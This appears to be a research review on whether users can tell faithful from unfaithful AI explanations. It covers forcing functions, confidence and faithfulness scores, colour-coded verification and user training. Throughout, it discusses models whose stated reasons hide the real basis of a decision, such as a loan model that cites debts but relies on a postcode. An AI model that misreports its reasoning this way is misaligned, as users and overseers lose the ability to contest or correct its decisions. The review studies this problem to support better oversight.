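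Every participant in these experiments decided before seeing the AI's advice, as in the update design of the meal experiment. Deciding first did not prevent overreliance. In a smaller test, 60 people answered two-option science questions with help from Llama 3.1, a language model made by Meta. Half received supporting explanations and counter-explanations adapted to their trust, and the other half received neither. When participants with high trust first chose the right answer and the model gave the wrong one, they switched to the model's answer 56% of the time without the adapted explanations and 42% of the time with them.

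These experiments measured reliance on right and wrong answers. In most of them, the explanations could not have been faithful, because a weighted random draw alone determined the simulated AI's answers. The experimenters separately had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write an argument for every possible answer and reasons to doubt it. People still made better decisions with this text, as in Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment about highlighted punctuation marks.

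With Llama 3.1, the explanations were more closely connected to the answers. The model produced ten lines of reasoning for each question, and the system adopted the answer that most of them reached. It then showed users with low trust one line of reasoning that supported this answer. That reasoning may have led to one of the ten votes, but it could not explain the vote as a whole. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test whether it faithfully described how the model reached even that one answer.

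A product would also need a way to measure how much its user trusts it at any moment. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate this from people's recent experience with the AI, such as how often it had been right. None of their five methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. For now, the approach depends on asking users how much they trust the AI, as the experimenters did after every question.

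### Questions about an AI's plan

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* points out that earlier studies of overreliance mostly used multiple-choice decisions with right and wrong answers. But many people use AI for longer work that has no single right answer. Some AI tools now show a plan before they produce a draft, and the plan is a kind of explanation because it is supposed to show the user how the AI went about the work.

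Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on such plans. They asked 214 people to review AI-written drafts for five tasks, including summarising a news article and analysing product reviews. In three of the tasks, the experimenters had put a mistake in the plan, such as a missing step, that carried over into the draft. Participants judged how ready the work was and wrote feedback on it. Accepting a flawed draft or plan counted as overreliance.

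Before giving this feedback, one group picked a step in the plan and stated what the AI must have assumed when it chose that step, either by selecting from a list or by writing an answer. Ghosh and colleagues call this skill "argument analysis". A second group practised hypothesis testing by picking the most important step and considering what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

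Overreliance was lowest in the group that considered assumptions and highest in the group that considered what might change, a statistically significant difference. However, no group that answered questions differed significantly from the group that answered none. The experiment therefore provides some evidence that the choice of question affects overreliance, but much less evidence that asking a question reduces it compared with asking none.

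Ghosh and colleagues recommend preferring questions about assumptions, but even these have weak support because the study's two analyses contradict each other. In the raw results, the group asked about assumptions gave the most accurate feedback. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between people and tasks, that group's odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half those of the group that answered no questions. They nevertheless describe the second analysis as consistent with the first.

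The experiment measured whether people noticed flawed work. It could not test whether they noticed unfaithful plans, meaning plans the system did not follow, because every draft followed its plan. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a real system may introduce or remove errors while carrying out a plan, and say they left this out to keep the experiment manageable. A reader could study an unfaithful plan closely, find every step sensible and still be mistaken about how the AI produced the draft.

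The interviews also revealed a risk that a forcing function could increase users' trust in an explanation that nobody has verified. One participant said that considering assumptions "gave insight into how the AI thinks", and others said it helped them understand the AI's motivation or how it had reached its plan. But the experimenters had instructed GPT-4o to list the assumptions behind each step and to add one distractor, and an assumption that a model writes for a step need not have influenced that step. The participants' sense of understanding the AI therefore went beyond the evidence, although the exercise may have helped them criticise the plan.

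Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) avoid some of this problem by starting with the user's reasoning. In an investment task, they compared an AI that recommends a decision with one that builds on the reasons the user has already given. The second AI fitted better into people's decision-making. Its user is partly evaluating comments on her own argument, so she has less need for an explanation of what led the AI to a recommendation. She would still need one if she suspected that something other than her reasons had shaped the AI's comments.

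### What thinking harder can reveal

Careful reading can help users notice faults that are visible in the explanation or the task, such as a missing ingredient in a list, a contradiction in an argument, or a wrong figure. But an unfaithful explanation may have no such faults. If a bank's model rejects an applicant because of her postcode, but the explanation gives her heavy debts as the reason, a loan officer could study the explanation carefully and find nothing wrong with it.

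Asking the officer to decide first might even increase her confidence in an unfaithful explanation. Suppose she decides to refuse because of the debts, then sees the same reason in the model's explanation. The agreement would reassure her about the model's reasoning, although the debts had no effect on its decision. The law students who approved a biased bail model did so because its explanation left out race and gender, and reading the explanation more carefully would not have helped them either.

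Thinking harder could also lead people to reject faithful explanations. If an explanation correctly attributed the bank model's decision to the postcode, a careful officer should object to the decision, because the postcode is a bad reason. But she might also conclude that no sensible system would decide on such grounds, and dismiss the explanation as an error. Most forcing functions prompt people to consider only whether a reason is good, not whether the model used it. They could therefore widen the correctness gap while leaving the faithfulness gap unchanged, or even making it negative.

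None of the forcing experiments described here can confirm or rule this out, because none measured whether people detect unfaithful explanations. Buçinca and colleagues used only faithful explanations, and Ghosh and colleagues used only plans that the drafts followed. Srinivasan and Thomason's simulated AI gave explanations that had no connection to how it chose its answers.

The best indirect evidence comes from Levy and colleagues' experiment on reasoning traces. Participants had to work out which steps had influenced later ones, so they could not treat the text as a mere sign of competence. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that asking people to predict a model's output from its explanation can count as a strong form of cognitive forcing, because it makes them pay attention. Levy and colleagues' task made a similar demand, but participants still did barely better than chance.

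That comparison is limited because Levy and colleagues did not examine whether the traces were faithful or compare people who had to think hard with people who did not. Still, the result suggests that inattention is only part of the problem. Baer and colleagues' participants also had to use the AI's highlighting in every round, yet many of those given the least faithful highlighting still thought they understood the AI.

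Supporters of cognitive forcing can reply that they never intended it to detect unfaithfulness. Buçinca and colleagues say developers should keep improving the faithfulness of explanations, among other properties, and they propose forcing as an addition that gets people to use the explanations. This division of labour is reasonable, and it suits the meal experiment, where an accurate list of ingredients let careful users catch the AI's mistakes. But it means that forcing depends on the explanations being faithful, which users cannot check by thinking. If an explanation is unfaithful, the interface makes people think carefully about reasons the model did not use.

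Forced reasoning might help more if it led people to gather new evidence. Ghosh and colleagues asked participants to imagine that a step in the plan had changed, but gave them no way to test their answers. An interface could run the system again with the change and show the result. For example, before accepting a refusal that cites debt, the loan officer could predict what would happen if the debt were much smaller, then resubmit the application with the lower figure. If the model still refused, she would have some reason to doubt its explanation.

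She could not be certain, because the applicant's low income might also have been enough for a refusal. She also would not learn from the test what the model had relied on instead. She would discover the postcode's effect only if she thought to change it, and an explanation that cites only debt gives her no reason to.

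## Showing users how uncertain or how faithful an explanation is

Few users will resubmit an application just to check whether an explanation is true. A developer can run tests for them and display the result beside the explanation as a percentage, a colour or a warning. The result is meant to give users outside evidence when they can't judge the explanation by reading it carefully.

A faithfulness indicator is a display that estimates how faithful an explanation is. Most scores that researchers have shown to users estimate something else, usually the chance that the answer is right, and users seem to interpret almost any percentage that way.

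### What a score can measure

In the earlier example, the bank's model refused an applicant because of her postcode, but the explanation cited her heavy debts. Whether a score would alert the loan officer to this mismatch depends on what the score measures.

| What the score measures | How a developer could obtain it | Likely score for this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | Read off the probability the model gives its own answer | High, if the model is confident |
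| Support from a source | Compare the explanation with a reference text, such as the bank's lending rules | High, because the rules list heavy debts as a ground for refusal |
| Agreement with the input | Compare the explanation with the application | High, because her debts are as stated |
| Faithfulness to the model's computation | Test whether the stated reason influenced the decision | Low, if the test is reliable |

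The officer would get a warning only from the score for faithfulness to the computation. Users may think a "faithful" label covers more than that score measures, because the word can also mean that a text matches its source or input.

### Two scores for explanations of images

*Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of such scores, using vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. These models sometimes invent visual details. The paper focuses on users who have no way to notice this because they cannot see the picture, such as blind people.

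The first of their scores, Visual Fidelity, is the share of an explanation's visual claims that a second vision-language model (the verifier) confirms. A language model turns each claim into a yes-or-no question, worded so that "yes" confirms the claim, and the verifier answers it using the picture.

> Visual Fidelity = number of "yes" answers ÷ number of questions

Contrastiveness measures how strongly the explanation supports the chosen answer compared with the alternatives. The system blanks out every mention of the possible answers in the explanation, so the explanation cannot score well just by repeating its conclusion. It then turns each possible answer into a statement, such as "The photo was taken at noon." Another model estimates the probability, P, that the blanked explanation implies each statement.

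> Contrastiveness = P(chosen answer) ÷ sum of P over all possible answers

He and colleagues illustrate both scores with a question about what time of day a photograph shows. The options are morning, noon, afternoon and dawn. The right answer is afternoon, but the model answers noon. It explains that the sun is at its highest point, that a clock on the building indicates the time, and that the light and shadows suggest the sun is at its peak.

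The claim about the shadows is false, and the explanation's Visual Fidelity is 0.50, meaning the verifier confirmed half of the claims it checked. For Contrastiveness, the explanation implies noon with a probability of 0.98, but also afternoon with 0.72. Morning and dawn are close to zero, so the score is 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.72 + about 0.01), or 0.57. The explanation mentions the clock but not the time it shows, which would have settled the question. Multiplying the two scores gives a combined score of about 0.29.

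On older metrics, which use only the text, the same explanation scored 0.98 for supporting the answer, 1.00 for adding information and 0.88 for fitting common sense. A reader who couldn't see the picture would probably also have rated it highly.

The automatic checking worked fairly well. When He and colleagues used GPT-4o both to write the questions and to answer them, experts who reviewed 210 questions judged about 95% of the questions and about 95% of the answers correct. Contrastiveness is harder to measure. Two experts who rated it by hand agreed only moderately with each other and with the automatic score.

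Neither score measures faithfulness to the model's computation. In the user tests, the model first gave its answer, then received that answer back with a request to explain it. Separating these steps does not ensure that the explanation reflects the model's own line of thought, although He et al. say it does. A model asked to justify "noon" can write a justification regardless of what led it to that answer.

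If the bank that refused the loan adapted these scores to loan applications, the explanation that cites the applicant's debts would do well on both. Her debts are in the application, and heavy debts support refusing her much more than approving her. The combined score would be close to 1 even though the explanation hides the real reason for the refusal.

### Effects on users' judgment

He and colleagues then tested whether the scores help people decide which answers to believe. Participants saw a question, the answer from LLaVA (a small open vision-language model) and its explanation, but not the picture. They marked the answer as correct or incorrect, or said they were unsure. In each condition, 30 participants judged ten answers each. Participants did not know that half of the answers were wrong. They earned ten cents for each correct judgment and lost ten cents for each incorrect one.

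A control group saw no score, and another group saw a random number presented as the AI's confidence that the explanation was correct. The table gives results for A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday pictures. Accuracy excludes "unsure" responses. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

| Shown with the explanation | Accuracy | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Correctness gap |
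|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 59.1% | 60.7% | 78.7% | 18 points |
| Random number | 59.9% | 50.7% | 69.3% | 19 points |
| Visual Fidelity | 62.9% | 58.7% | 82.7% | 24 points |
| Contrastiveness | 64.1% | 56.7% | 84.7% | 28 points |
| Both, side by side | 66.4% | 48.7% | 81.3% | 33 points |
| The two multiplied | 70.2% | 45.3% | 81.3% | 36 points |

With the combined score, accuracy rose by 11.1 percentage points and overreliance fell by 15.4. But showing people random numbers also reduced overreliance by 10 points. Those people became more cautious, accepting fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, and their correctness gap hardly changed. The combined score doubled the gap without making people reject more right answers, which is much better evidence of improved judgment than the fall in overreliance is.

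The second set of questions, VizWiz, came from blind and low-vision people who had photographed something and asked about it. On these questions, He and colleagues tested only Visual Fidelity. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 64.7%, and the acceptance of wrong answers fell from 55.3% to 44.7%. They had no random-number group for these questions, so it is hard to say how much of that fall was due to general caution.

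Users were sometimes more accurate when they saw a description instead of a number. In place of a percentage for Visual Fidelity, one group saw up to two visual claims that the verifier had confirmed and up to two that it had not. Their accuracy on the everyday pictures was 68.6%, compared with 62.9% for users who saw the number. For Contrastiveness, users who saw a list of the other answers that the explanation also supported had an accuracy of 61.3%, slightly below the 64.1% for those who saw the number. A specific claim that failed a check is probably easier to use than a list of rival answers.

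In a follow-up, participants saw the answer alone, then the explanation, then the score. They became much more willing to commit themselves. Depending on the condition, 58% to 86% were unsure at the start, and at most 10% were at the end. However, they were not reliably more accurate when they did commit. He et al. say that accuracy increased along the way, but in two of the nine conditions it was lower at the end than at the start.

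All these results concern wrong answers. Participants did not have to judge whether an explanation described the model's reasons, so the experiment provides no evidence about the faithfulness gap. The participants were also graduates in the United States from whom the experimenters withheld a picture, not blind users. A blind person who uses such a tool every day knows more about how it fails, and can take another photograph or ask a second question. He et al. call for extensive testing with blind and low-vision people.

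### How well the scores predict right answers

A score can help users only if it is higher when the answer is right. One measure of this is calibration error, the gap between the displayed score and the share of answers that are right. If a system shows "80%" beside ten answers and six are right, the error for that group is 20 percentage points, or 0.20. To get an overall figure, researchers group the answers by score and average the groups' errors, giving larger groups more weight.

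He and colleagues showed different groups four kinds of score under an identical label. The better calibrated scores tended to produce more accurate users.

| Score, all with the same label | Calibration error in the study | Users' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The two multiplied | 0.133 | 70.2% |
| Average of the two | 0.227 | 66.2% |
| Contrastiveness | 0.237 | 69.1% |
| Visual Fidelity | 0.270 | 61.3% |

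Calibration error reportedly explained about 60% of the variance in users' accuracy and in their overreliance. Calibration plausibly matters, but four data points are too few to tell how much, because a relationship this strong could easily appear by chance.

Calibration also depends on how often the model is right. On the full set of everyday questions, LLaVA answered about 70% correctly, and the average of the two scores was better calibrated than their product (0.109 against 0.164). In the user study's sample, half of the answers were wrong, and the product was better calibrated. A developer who relied on the user study might therefore choose the wrong score for an application whose model is usually right. Conversely, a score chosen for a model that is usually right might be the wrong one if the questions turn out to be harder than the developer expected.

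The model's own confidence in its answer is an obvious alternative to scores based on its explanation. On the full set of everyday questions, LLaVA's confidence had a calibration error of only 0.046, well below that of any explanation-based score. On a much harder set of specialist questions, its confidence had an error of 0.356, compared with 0.144 for the product of the two scores. Scoring the explanation may thus be most useful where the model's confidence is badly calibrated. But He and colleagues never showed users the model's confidence, so we do not know whether the users in their study would have done even better with it.

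Using a strong verifier has another drawback. GPT-4o answered 91% of the everyday questions correctly, far more than LLaVA, so if a developer can afford to have it check LLaVA's explanations, it would be simpler to have it answer the questions. He and colleagues partly answer this objection by finding that two smaller open models produced broadly comparable Visual Fidelity scores as verifiers, but they did not show those scores to users.

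### Changing the label on a score

The most important result for faithfulness indicators comes from an experiment in which He and colleagues showed three groups the same combined score under different labels. They told the first group that the score was the AI's confidence that the explanation was correct, the second that it was confidence that the explanation accurately described the image, and the third that it was confidence that the explanation ruled out the other choices. Accuracy was 70.2%, 67.5% and 68.5%, respectively, and each group accepted 44% or 45% of the wrong answers.

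Relabelling Visual Fidelity also made little difference. The largest change was for Contrastiveness, where accuracy was 64.1% under its proper label and 69.1% under the general one. With 30 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance. He and colleagues conclude that users respond to the number and largely ignore what it supposedly describes.

This was reasonable, since the participants had to judge answers without seeing the picture, and the number was their only new evidence. Their behavior suggests that users who saw a faithfulness score would also read it as the chance that the answer is right. This is an extrapolation, because every label began with "AI Confidence that" and none mentioned what had led the model to its answer. Someone who wanted to contest a decision might read the label more carefully than someone paid to sort right answers from wrong ones.

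If users do read a faithfulness score this way, even a perfect score would mislead them in two of the four loan cases:

- **Faithful explanation, wrong refusal.** The explanation cites the clerk's mistyped debt figure, which the model did use, so the faithfulness score is high. The officer takes it as a sign that the refusal is right and doesn't look for the typing error.
- **Unfaithful explanation, right refusal.** The explanation cites debt instead of the postcode, so the faithfulness score is low. The officer concludes that the refusal is probably wrong and approves a loan that the applicant cannot repay.

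In the other two cases, faithfulness and correctness agree, so the misreading doesn't harm the decision. A high score encourages the officer to accept a right refusal that has a faithful explanation, and a low score makes her suspicious of a wrong refusal that has an unfaithful one. An experiment that used mostly these two cases would make the indicator look very effective.

A user who does read labels might make the opposite mistake and take "confidence that the explanation is correct: 95%" to mean that the model has given its real reasons, when the score reflects only whether the explanation matches the input. The bank's applicant could receive such a label with the letter that hides the role of her postcode.

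Developers might avoid some of this confusion by replacing the percentage with a statement such as "The decision stayed the same when we reduced the debt," which is hard to mistake for the chance that the refusal is right. The better results when Visual Fidelity was described give this idea a little support, though that experiment concerned wrong answers and claims about pictures.

### Confidence in words, and the length of an explanation

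Language models can also express doubt in the explanation itself. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the model's internal confidence. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

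With ordinary explanations, people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, they rated the right one more likely to be correct about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time, so it contained useful information about their reliability that their explanations did not convey.

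Steyvers and colleagues next varied the wording and length of the explanations, which began with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some were long, some were short, and some gave only the answer and the level of certainty. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for the long explanations and 34 for the short ones.

People's confidence closely followed the wording. It also rose with the length of the explanation, although length did not indicate whether the answer was right. Participants were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones with long explanations than with a bare statement of certainty. Shortening explanations will therefore probably make users less confident without improving their ability to tell which answers are right.

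Matching the wording to the model's real confidence looked more promising. Steyvers and colleagues examined this by reanalysing responses they already had, rather than running a separate experiment. They kept those in which the wording happened to match, such as "I am not sure" with an answer in which the model had little confidence. For these responses, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations.

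Participants also chose their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and these answers did not become more accurate. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Participants chose the model's answer in 82% of cases. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful to someone who can look up the correct one, ask an expert or put off the decision, but the experiment allowed none of these.

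These results concern right and wrong answers, but the method also makes the explanations less faithful. To produce uncertain explanations, the experimenters told the model to say that it was not sure, and it often gave reasons for its doubt. One question asked what two carts have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. In the long, uncertain version, it said it was unsure because the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

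The instruction had prompted this doubt, so we cannot assume that the stated reason is why the model was uncertain. Such an explanation may give the user a more accurate idea of the answer's reliability but a less accurate idea of the model's reasoning. The version that said only "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" avoids this problem because it gives no reason.

### Colour codes and reported trust

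Designers like colour coding because users can take it in at a glance. The evidence for it is mostly people's opinions of it. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) showed 208 IBM employees an imaginary chatbot's answer next to a source text. In the first of two experiments, the question was which films Beyoncé had starred in, and about half of the answer contradicted the source. Participants rated the plain answer, then six versions that used colours or numbers to show how well each part matched the source.

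Average trust in the system was 2.6 on a seven-point scale for the plain answer and between 3.2 and 3.6 for the marked versions. In the second experiment, with new questions about medicine and human resources, trust rose for five of the six designs. Participants most liked the design that coloured every phrase on a scale from red to green.

Trust rose although the text was identical, including its mistakes. That may be sensible, since a system that points out its own errors deserves more trust. Do and colleagues see signs that the markings calibrate trust, because people who had first thought the answer accurate lowered their trust, while those who had noticed errors raised it. But only 17 people in the first experiment and 13 in the second had thought the answer accurate, and people who give an unusually high rating the first time tend to give a lower one the second time anyway.

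The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether marking an answer makes it easier to check. In the first, participants rated three of the marked designs easier to check than the plain answer. In the second, they rated none easier and two harder, perhaps because there were more coloured words to look at. Neither experiment by Do and colleagues measured whether participants spotted more errors. The researchers assigned the scores by hand in the first experiment, and in the second they calculated them from an error-free version of the answer, which a real product would not have.

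*Glanceable Verification Indicators for AI-Assisted Storytelling* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in a setting closer to ordinary use. In it, 26 creative professionals developed climate stories with an AI assistant that quoted from research documents. Both versions of the assistant had numbered badges that linked to the documents. In one version, coloured underlines also showed whether each quotation matched its source closely (green), partly (yellow) or poorly (red), and clicking on a quotation opened the source at the right place. In the other version, the quotations were plain text.

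Participants reported more trust with the underlines, at 5.1 out of 7 compared with 4.6. They also held the cursor over citations about six times as often, but the plain version had no underlines to hover over, so these totals aren't directly comparable. Hovers over the badges, which both versions had, fell from about 90 to 30 with the underlines. Participants opened sources 2.6 times on average with the underlines and 1.8 times without. That difference could be chance, although the paper's summary lists it among the benefits.

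People paid more attention to doubtful quotations, hovering over each yellow or red underline more often than over each green one. Xu and colleagues checked all 84 quotations marked yellow or red and found that 79 were wrong, including 37 that the AI had made up. They did not report how many green quotations were wrong, or whether participants removed the wrong ones from their stories. The experiment therefore shows that people noticed the colours and trusted the system more, but not whether they judged its answers better.

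In both experiments the colours measured support from a source, not faithfulness to the model's computation.

### Uncertainty about the explanation itself

Before chatbots made written explanations common, *Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) studied uncertainty in explanations shown as bar charts. Participants used a system that rated wines from chemical measurements, and each bar showed how many points a property such as alcohol added to or subtracted from the rating. Because the measurements were uncertain, so were the lengths of the bars.

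One version of the system displayed this uncertainty as a range around each bar. Another, which the experimenters called "Suppress", shortened the bars for unreliable measurements and gave more weight to reliable ones. The experimenters analysed data from 131 people. Compared with ordinary bars, displaying the ranges slowed decisions from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds and improved neither reported trust nor judgment. With Suppress, people reported more trust and judged nearly 14 of 15 wines correctly, compared with 12.6 with ordinary bars.

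The second result provides little evidence about whether people can spot wrong answers. Wang and colleagues chose wines on which the system performed well, so anyone who followed it more closely did better. They deliberately left misplaced trust for later work.

They did, however, measure faithfulness to the model by comparing the score implied by an explanation with the model's own score. In simulations, suppression reduced the average gap between the two scores across the possible values of an uncertain measurement. They used this gap to compare methods and did not show it to users.

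Such an average can hide an unfaithful explanation of a single decision. In an interview, one participant saw the contribution of alcohol shrink from −6.1 points to −0.1. If the model had relied heavily on the alcohol reading for that wine, the shorter bar would be unfaithful. Wang and colleagues also describe a method that retrains the model to depend less on unreliable measurements, which would make the short bar accurate. If a developer adjusts only the chart and not the model, users may come to trust an explanation more because it leaves out an awkward part of the model's reasoning.

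The interviews also suggest that people may use displayed uncertainty to defend what they already believe. One participant thought a wine's low level of vinegar taint should have raised its score, but the system subtracted 0.1 points for it. When she saw that this figure was uncertain by one point, she decided the true contribution was probably positive and raised her own estimate.

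## Teaching users how explanations fail

Explanations are useful only to people who know how to read them. Supporters of teaching believe users misread explanations because nobody has told them what an explanation can and cannot show.

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) observed such misreadings when they interviewed nine people with no training in machine learning. The interviews were about an applicant called Alex, who wanted a higher credit card limit and had received a score of 31 from an AI model. Participants studied three explanations of the score, one at a time. A feature importance chart showed how much each fact about Alex had raised or lowered his score. A counterfactual explanation gave the smallest changes that would have earned him a better score. A set of response curves ("individual conditional expectation" plots) showed how his score would change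 if a single fact varied and the rest stayed the same.

Xuan and colleagues asked the same four questions about each explanation, although no single explanation could answer all four. Participants mostly read the displayed information correctly. When it didn't contain the answer, they rarely noticed, and they inferred one from their own assumptions. Four of the nine participants assumed that the feature importance chart showed how Alex's score would respond if a fact about him changed. One reasoned that because three features had lowered the score, their values must be low and Alex should raise them, but a value that is too high can also lower a score. All nine used the response curves to judge which features had mattered most to Alex's score, although the curves don't show this.

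Showing all three explanations together did not reliably help. One participant wrongly ranked the features by looking at the curves, then took the feature importance chart as confirmation that the curves could be read that way.

These participants misread explanations that were working as intended, which is a different problem from believing an unfaithful one. *Why do explanations fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) also separates failures of the system from failures in what users infer. It recommends that developers test faithfulness first, because this is a technical task that doesn't require users. Until developers do this reliably, users will face both problems, and a lesson that helps with one may not help with the other.

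### Four kinds of teaching

Teaching can take at least four forms. The table applies them to the bank whose model refuses some applicants because of their postcode, though the explanation given is their debts.

| Kind of teaching | What the loan officer would receive | What it would tell her about a particular refusal |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | A course on how language models work, including that their stated reasons may be false | Nothing specific |
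| Disclosure of known limits | A notice that this model's explanations have left out the postcode in tests | That the postcode is worth checking |
| Practice with feedback | Past refusals to judge as faithfully or unfaithfully explained, with the answer after each | Whether it resembles the unfaithful ones she has seen |
| Correction during use | A message when she draws a conclusion that the explanation cannot support | That her inference is mistaken |

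Researchers have studied all four, but mostly to see whether people understand a system better, trust it more appropriately or make better decisions.

### Literacy and disclosed limits

The broadest approach is to teach people about machine learning in general. *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance* (Chiang and Yin, 2022) tested this before chatbots were common. The experiment measured reliance on a model, so it can show whether people use the model's answers well, but not whether they recognise unfaithful explanations.

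In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested disclosure, a more specific intervention, with 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant rated 15 AI predictions about photographs of skin lesions. Each photograph came with a score for the likelihood of melanoma and a map of the pixels that had most influenced the prediction. A second score indicated how reliable the prediction was, based on how closely the image matched the model's training data.

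Before the task, participants received one of five introductions. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups each saw two examples, either both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The fifth group, the limitations group, also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction and its explanation even though the lesion was the same.

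This did not lower trust. The limitations group's trust in individual predictions averaged about 73 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 67 for the group that saw no examples. Its estimates of the predictions' accuracy were also about six points higher. A longer questionnaire at the end showed a similar difference, but it was no longer statistically significant after Ventura and colleagues adjusted for factors such as people's general willingness to trust AI. Inattention is an unlikely explanation, because the limitations group scored higher than the others on a check of whether participants had taken in the introduction.

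The small rise in trust may not have come from the disclosure, because the limitations group had seen two examples as well as the warning, while the comparison group had seen neither. A fairer comparison is with the group that saw one confident and one unconfident example but no distorted photographs. The limitations group did not differ significantly from that group in trust or estimated accuracy.

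Ventura and colleagues also tested whether disclosure brought people's ratings closer to the system's real performance, which they measured in six ways. The limitations group differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six comparisons for trust and four for estimated accuracy, differences the researchers describe as inconsistent. The cases people saw explained far more of the variation than the introductions did. Ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but participants never learned whether a prediction was right, so they had little to learn from.

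Participants gave ratings but never accepted or rejected a prediction, so the experiment has no result on decisions. Its measure of calibration concerns the accuracy of answers, and participants did not have to judge whether a map of pixels was faithful.

Disclosing this limit could even mislead people about faithfulness. Bove and colleagues point out that a model's own behaviour can change abruptly between similar inputs, and a faithful explanation will then change with it. Someone who sees the map change when the photograph is slightly blurred may conclude that the map is unreliable, even when it is accurately reflecting a change in the model's behaviour.

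### Practice with feedback

People may learn more from judging cases than from reading about limits. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) built tutorials to teach people the patterns a model had found. The task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by people who had never stayed at the hotel. People find this hard, but a simple model was right 86% of the time.

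In the main form of the tutorial, participants judged ten reviews. After each judgment, they saw the right answer, the model's answer and the ten words that had most influenced it, coloured by whether the model associated them with genuine or fake reviews. The model associated "Chicago" with fake reviews, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city rather than particular places in it. Another form listed rules from scientific papers, for example that fake reviews contain more superlatives.

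In the first experiment, 480 participants judged 20 new reviews without help. Accuracy was about 60% after the tutorials and lower without one. Only two of the five tutorials, the rules and a set of randomly chosen examples, were clearly better than no training. Examples that an algorithm had selected to cover or repeat the important words did no better than random ones. Nearly three quarters of those who took a tutorial called it useful. About 90% said so of the rules combined with selected examples, although that version did not clearly improve judgments. In a second experiment, also with 480 participants, accuracy was higher, at about 70%, when the coloured words stayed available during the test. Lai and colleagues note that people in an earlier study had improved by a similar amount with hardly any training.

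These results concern right and wrong answers. The highlighted words came directly from the model's weights, so the explanations were faithful in what they showed. Participants also could not learn when the model fails, because it happened to classify all ten practice reviews correctly. Lai and colleagues drew these examples from the model's training data, where it makes fewer mistakes than on new reviews. A tutorial made this way can make people think too highly of the model.

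In interviews before the experiments, all 12 participants who had seen selected examples were confused about why the model had highlighted certain words, and they made up reasons to help them remember. One summed up his rules as "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive." Like the people who misread Alex's explanations, they guessed, and they could not tell from feedback about the right answer whether their guesses about the model were true.

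Teaching people to recognise unfaithful explanations would require feedback about faithfulness. Trainees would see a mixture of faithful and unfaithful explanations, judge each one, and then learn whether the stated reason had influenced the answer. No controlled test of such training appears to have been published. The feedback in Baer and colleagues' experiment covered only what the AI had decided, not whether its highlighting was faithful.

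Training could be tested with material like that in *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which planted omissions, contradictions and invented details in AI reasoning about moral scenarios with pictures and studied how 800 people responded. People tended to trust the reasoning if they agreed with its outcome, regardless of its flaws. A confident tone made them less critical, although it barely changed how much they agreed with the AI or said they trusted it. The study offered no training and measured whether people noticed flaws in the text, not whether they could tell what had led the model to its answer. But it suggests that training could start by having users judge the reasoning separately from the conclusion.

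Training on planted flaws would only be a start, since a trainee could learn to spot contradictions and still not notice that an explanation leaves out the applicant's postcode. Pairs of loan applications like those that exposed Claude Sonnet 4's inconsistency would be closer to the real problem. A trainee could read the reasons for one refusal, guess whether the stated debt ratio had been decisive, and then see the model approve a financially identical applicant.

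### Correction during use

Xuan and colleagues designed the Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that sits beside an explanation and corrects a misreading when the user's question reveals it. Course designers, by contrast, have to anticipate mistakes that users may make months later. The chatbot relies on a prepared description of what each type of explanation is for, how it is made, and which conclusions it cannot support.

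Suppose a user is looking at Alex's response curves and asks which feature mattered most. A language model works out what she wants to know and checks it against the description of response curves. According to the description, the curves can't support conclusions about importance, so the chatbot tells her that they show what would happen if one feature changed, not how much it contributed to the current score. It then shows her a feature importance chart and explains why that chart can answer her question. Ordinary software calculates the chart from the credit model, so the language model can't invent the figures. If the curves could have answered her question, the chatbot would have used them.

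The design draws on research on misconceptions, which found that people revise a false belief more readily when someone explains why it is wrong and also supplies a correct alternative. To separate the effects of these two elements, Xuan and colleagues compared three conditions in an online experiment, with results from 316 people. One group saw only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. Another used a restricted chatbot that pointed out unsupported conclusions but offered no better explanation. The third used the full Navigator. About half of each group worked with feature importance charts and half with response curves.

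The chatbot groups practised on two applicants and had to ask at least five questions about each. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the ten, the right response was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct responses | Explanation only | Restricted chatbot | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature importance, answerable questions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
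| Feature importance, unanswerable questions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Response curves, unanswerable questions | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

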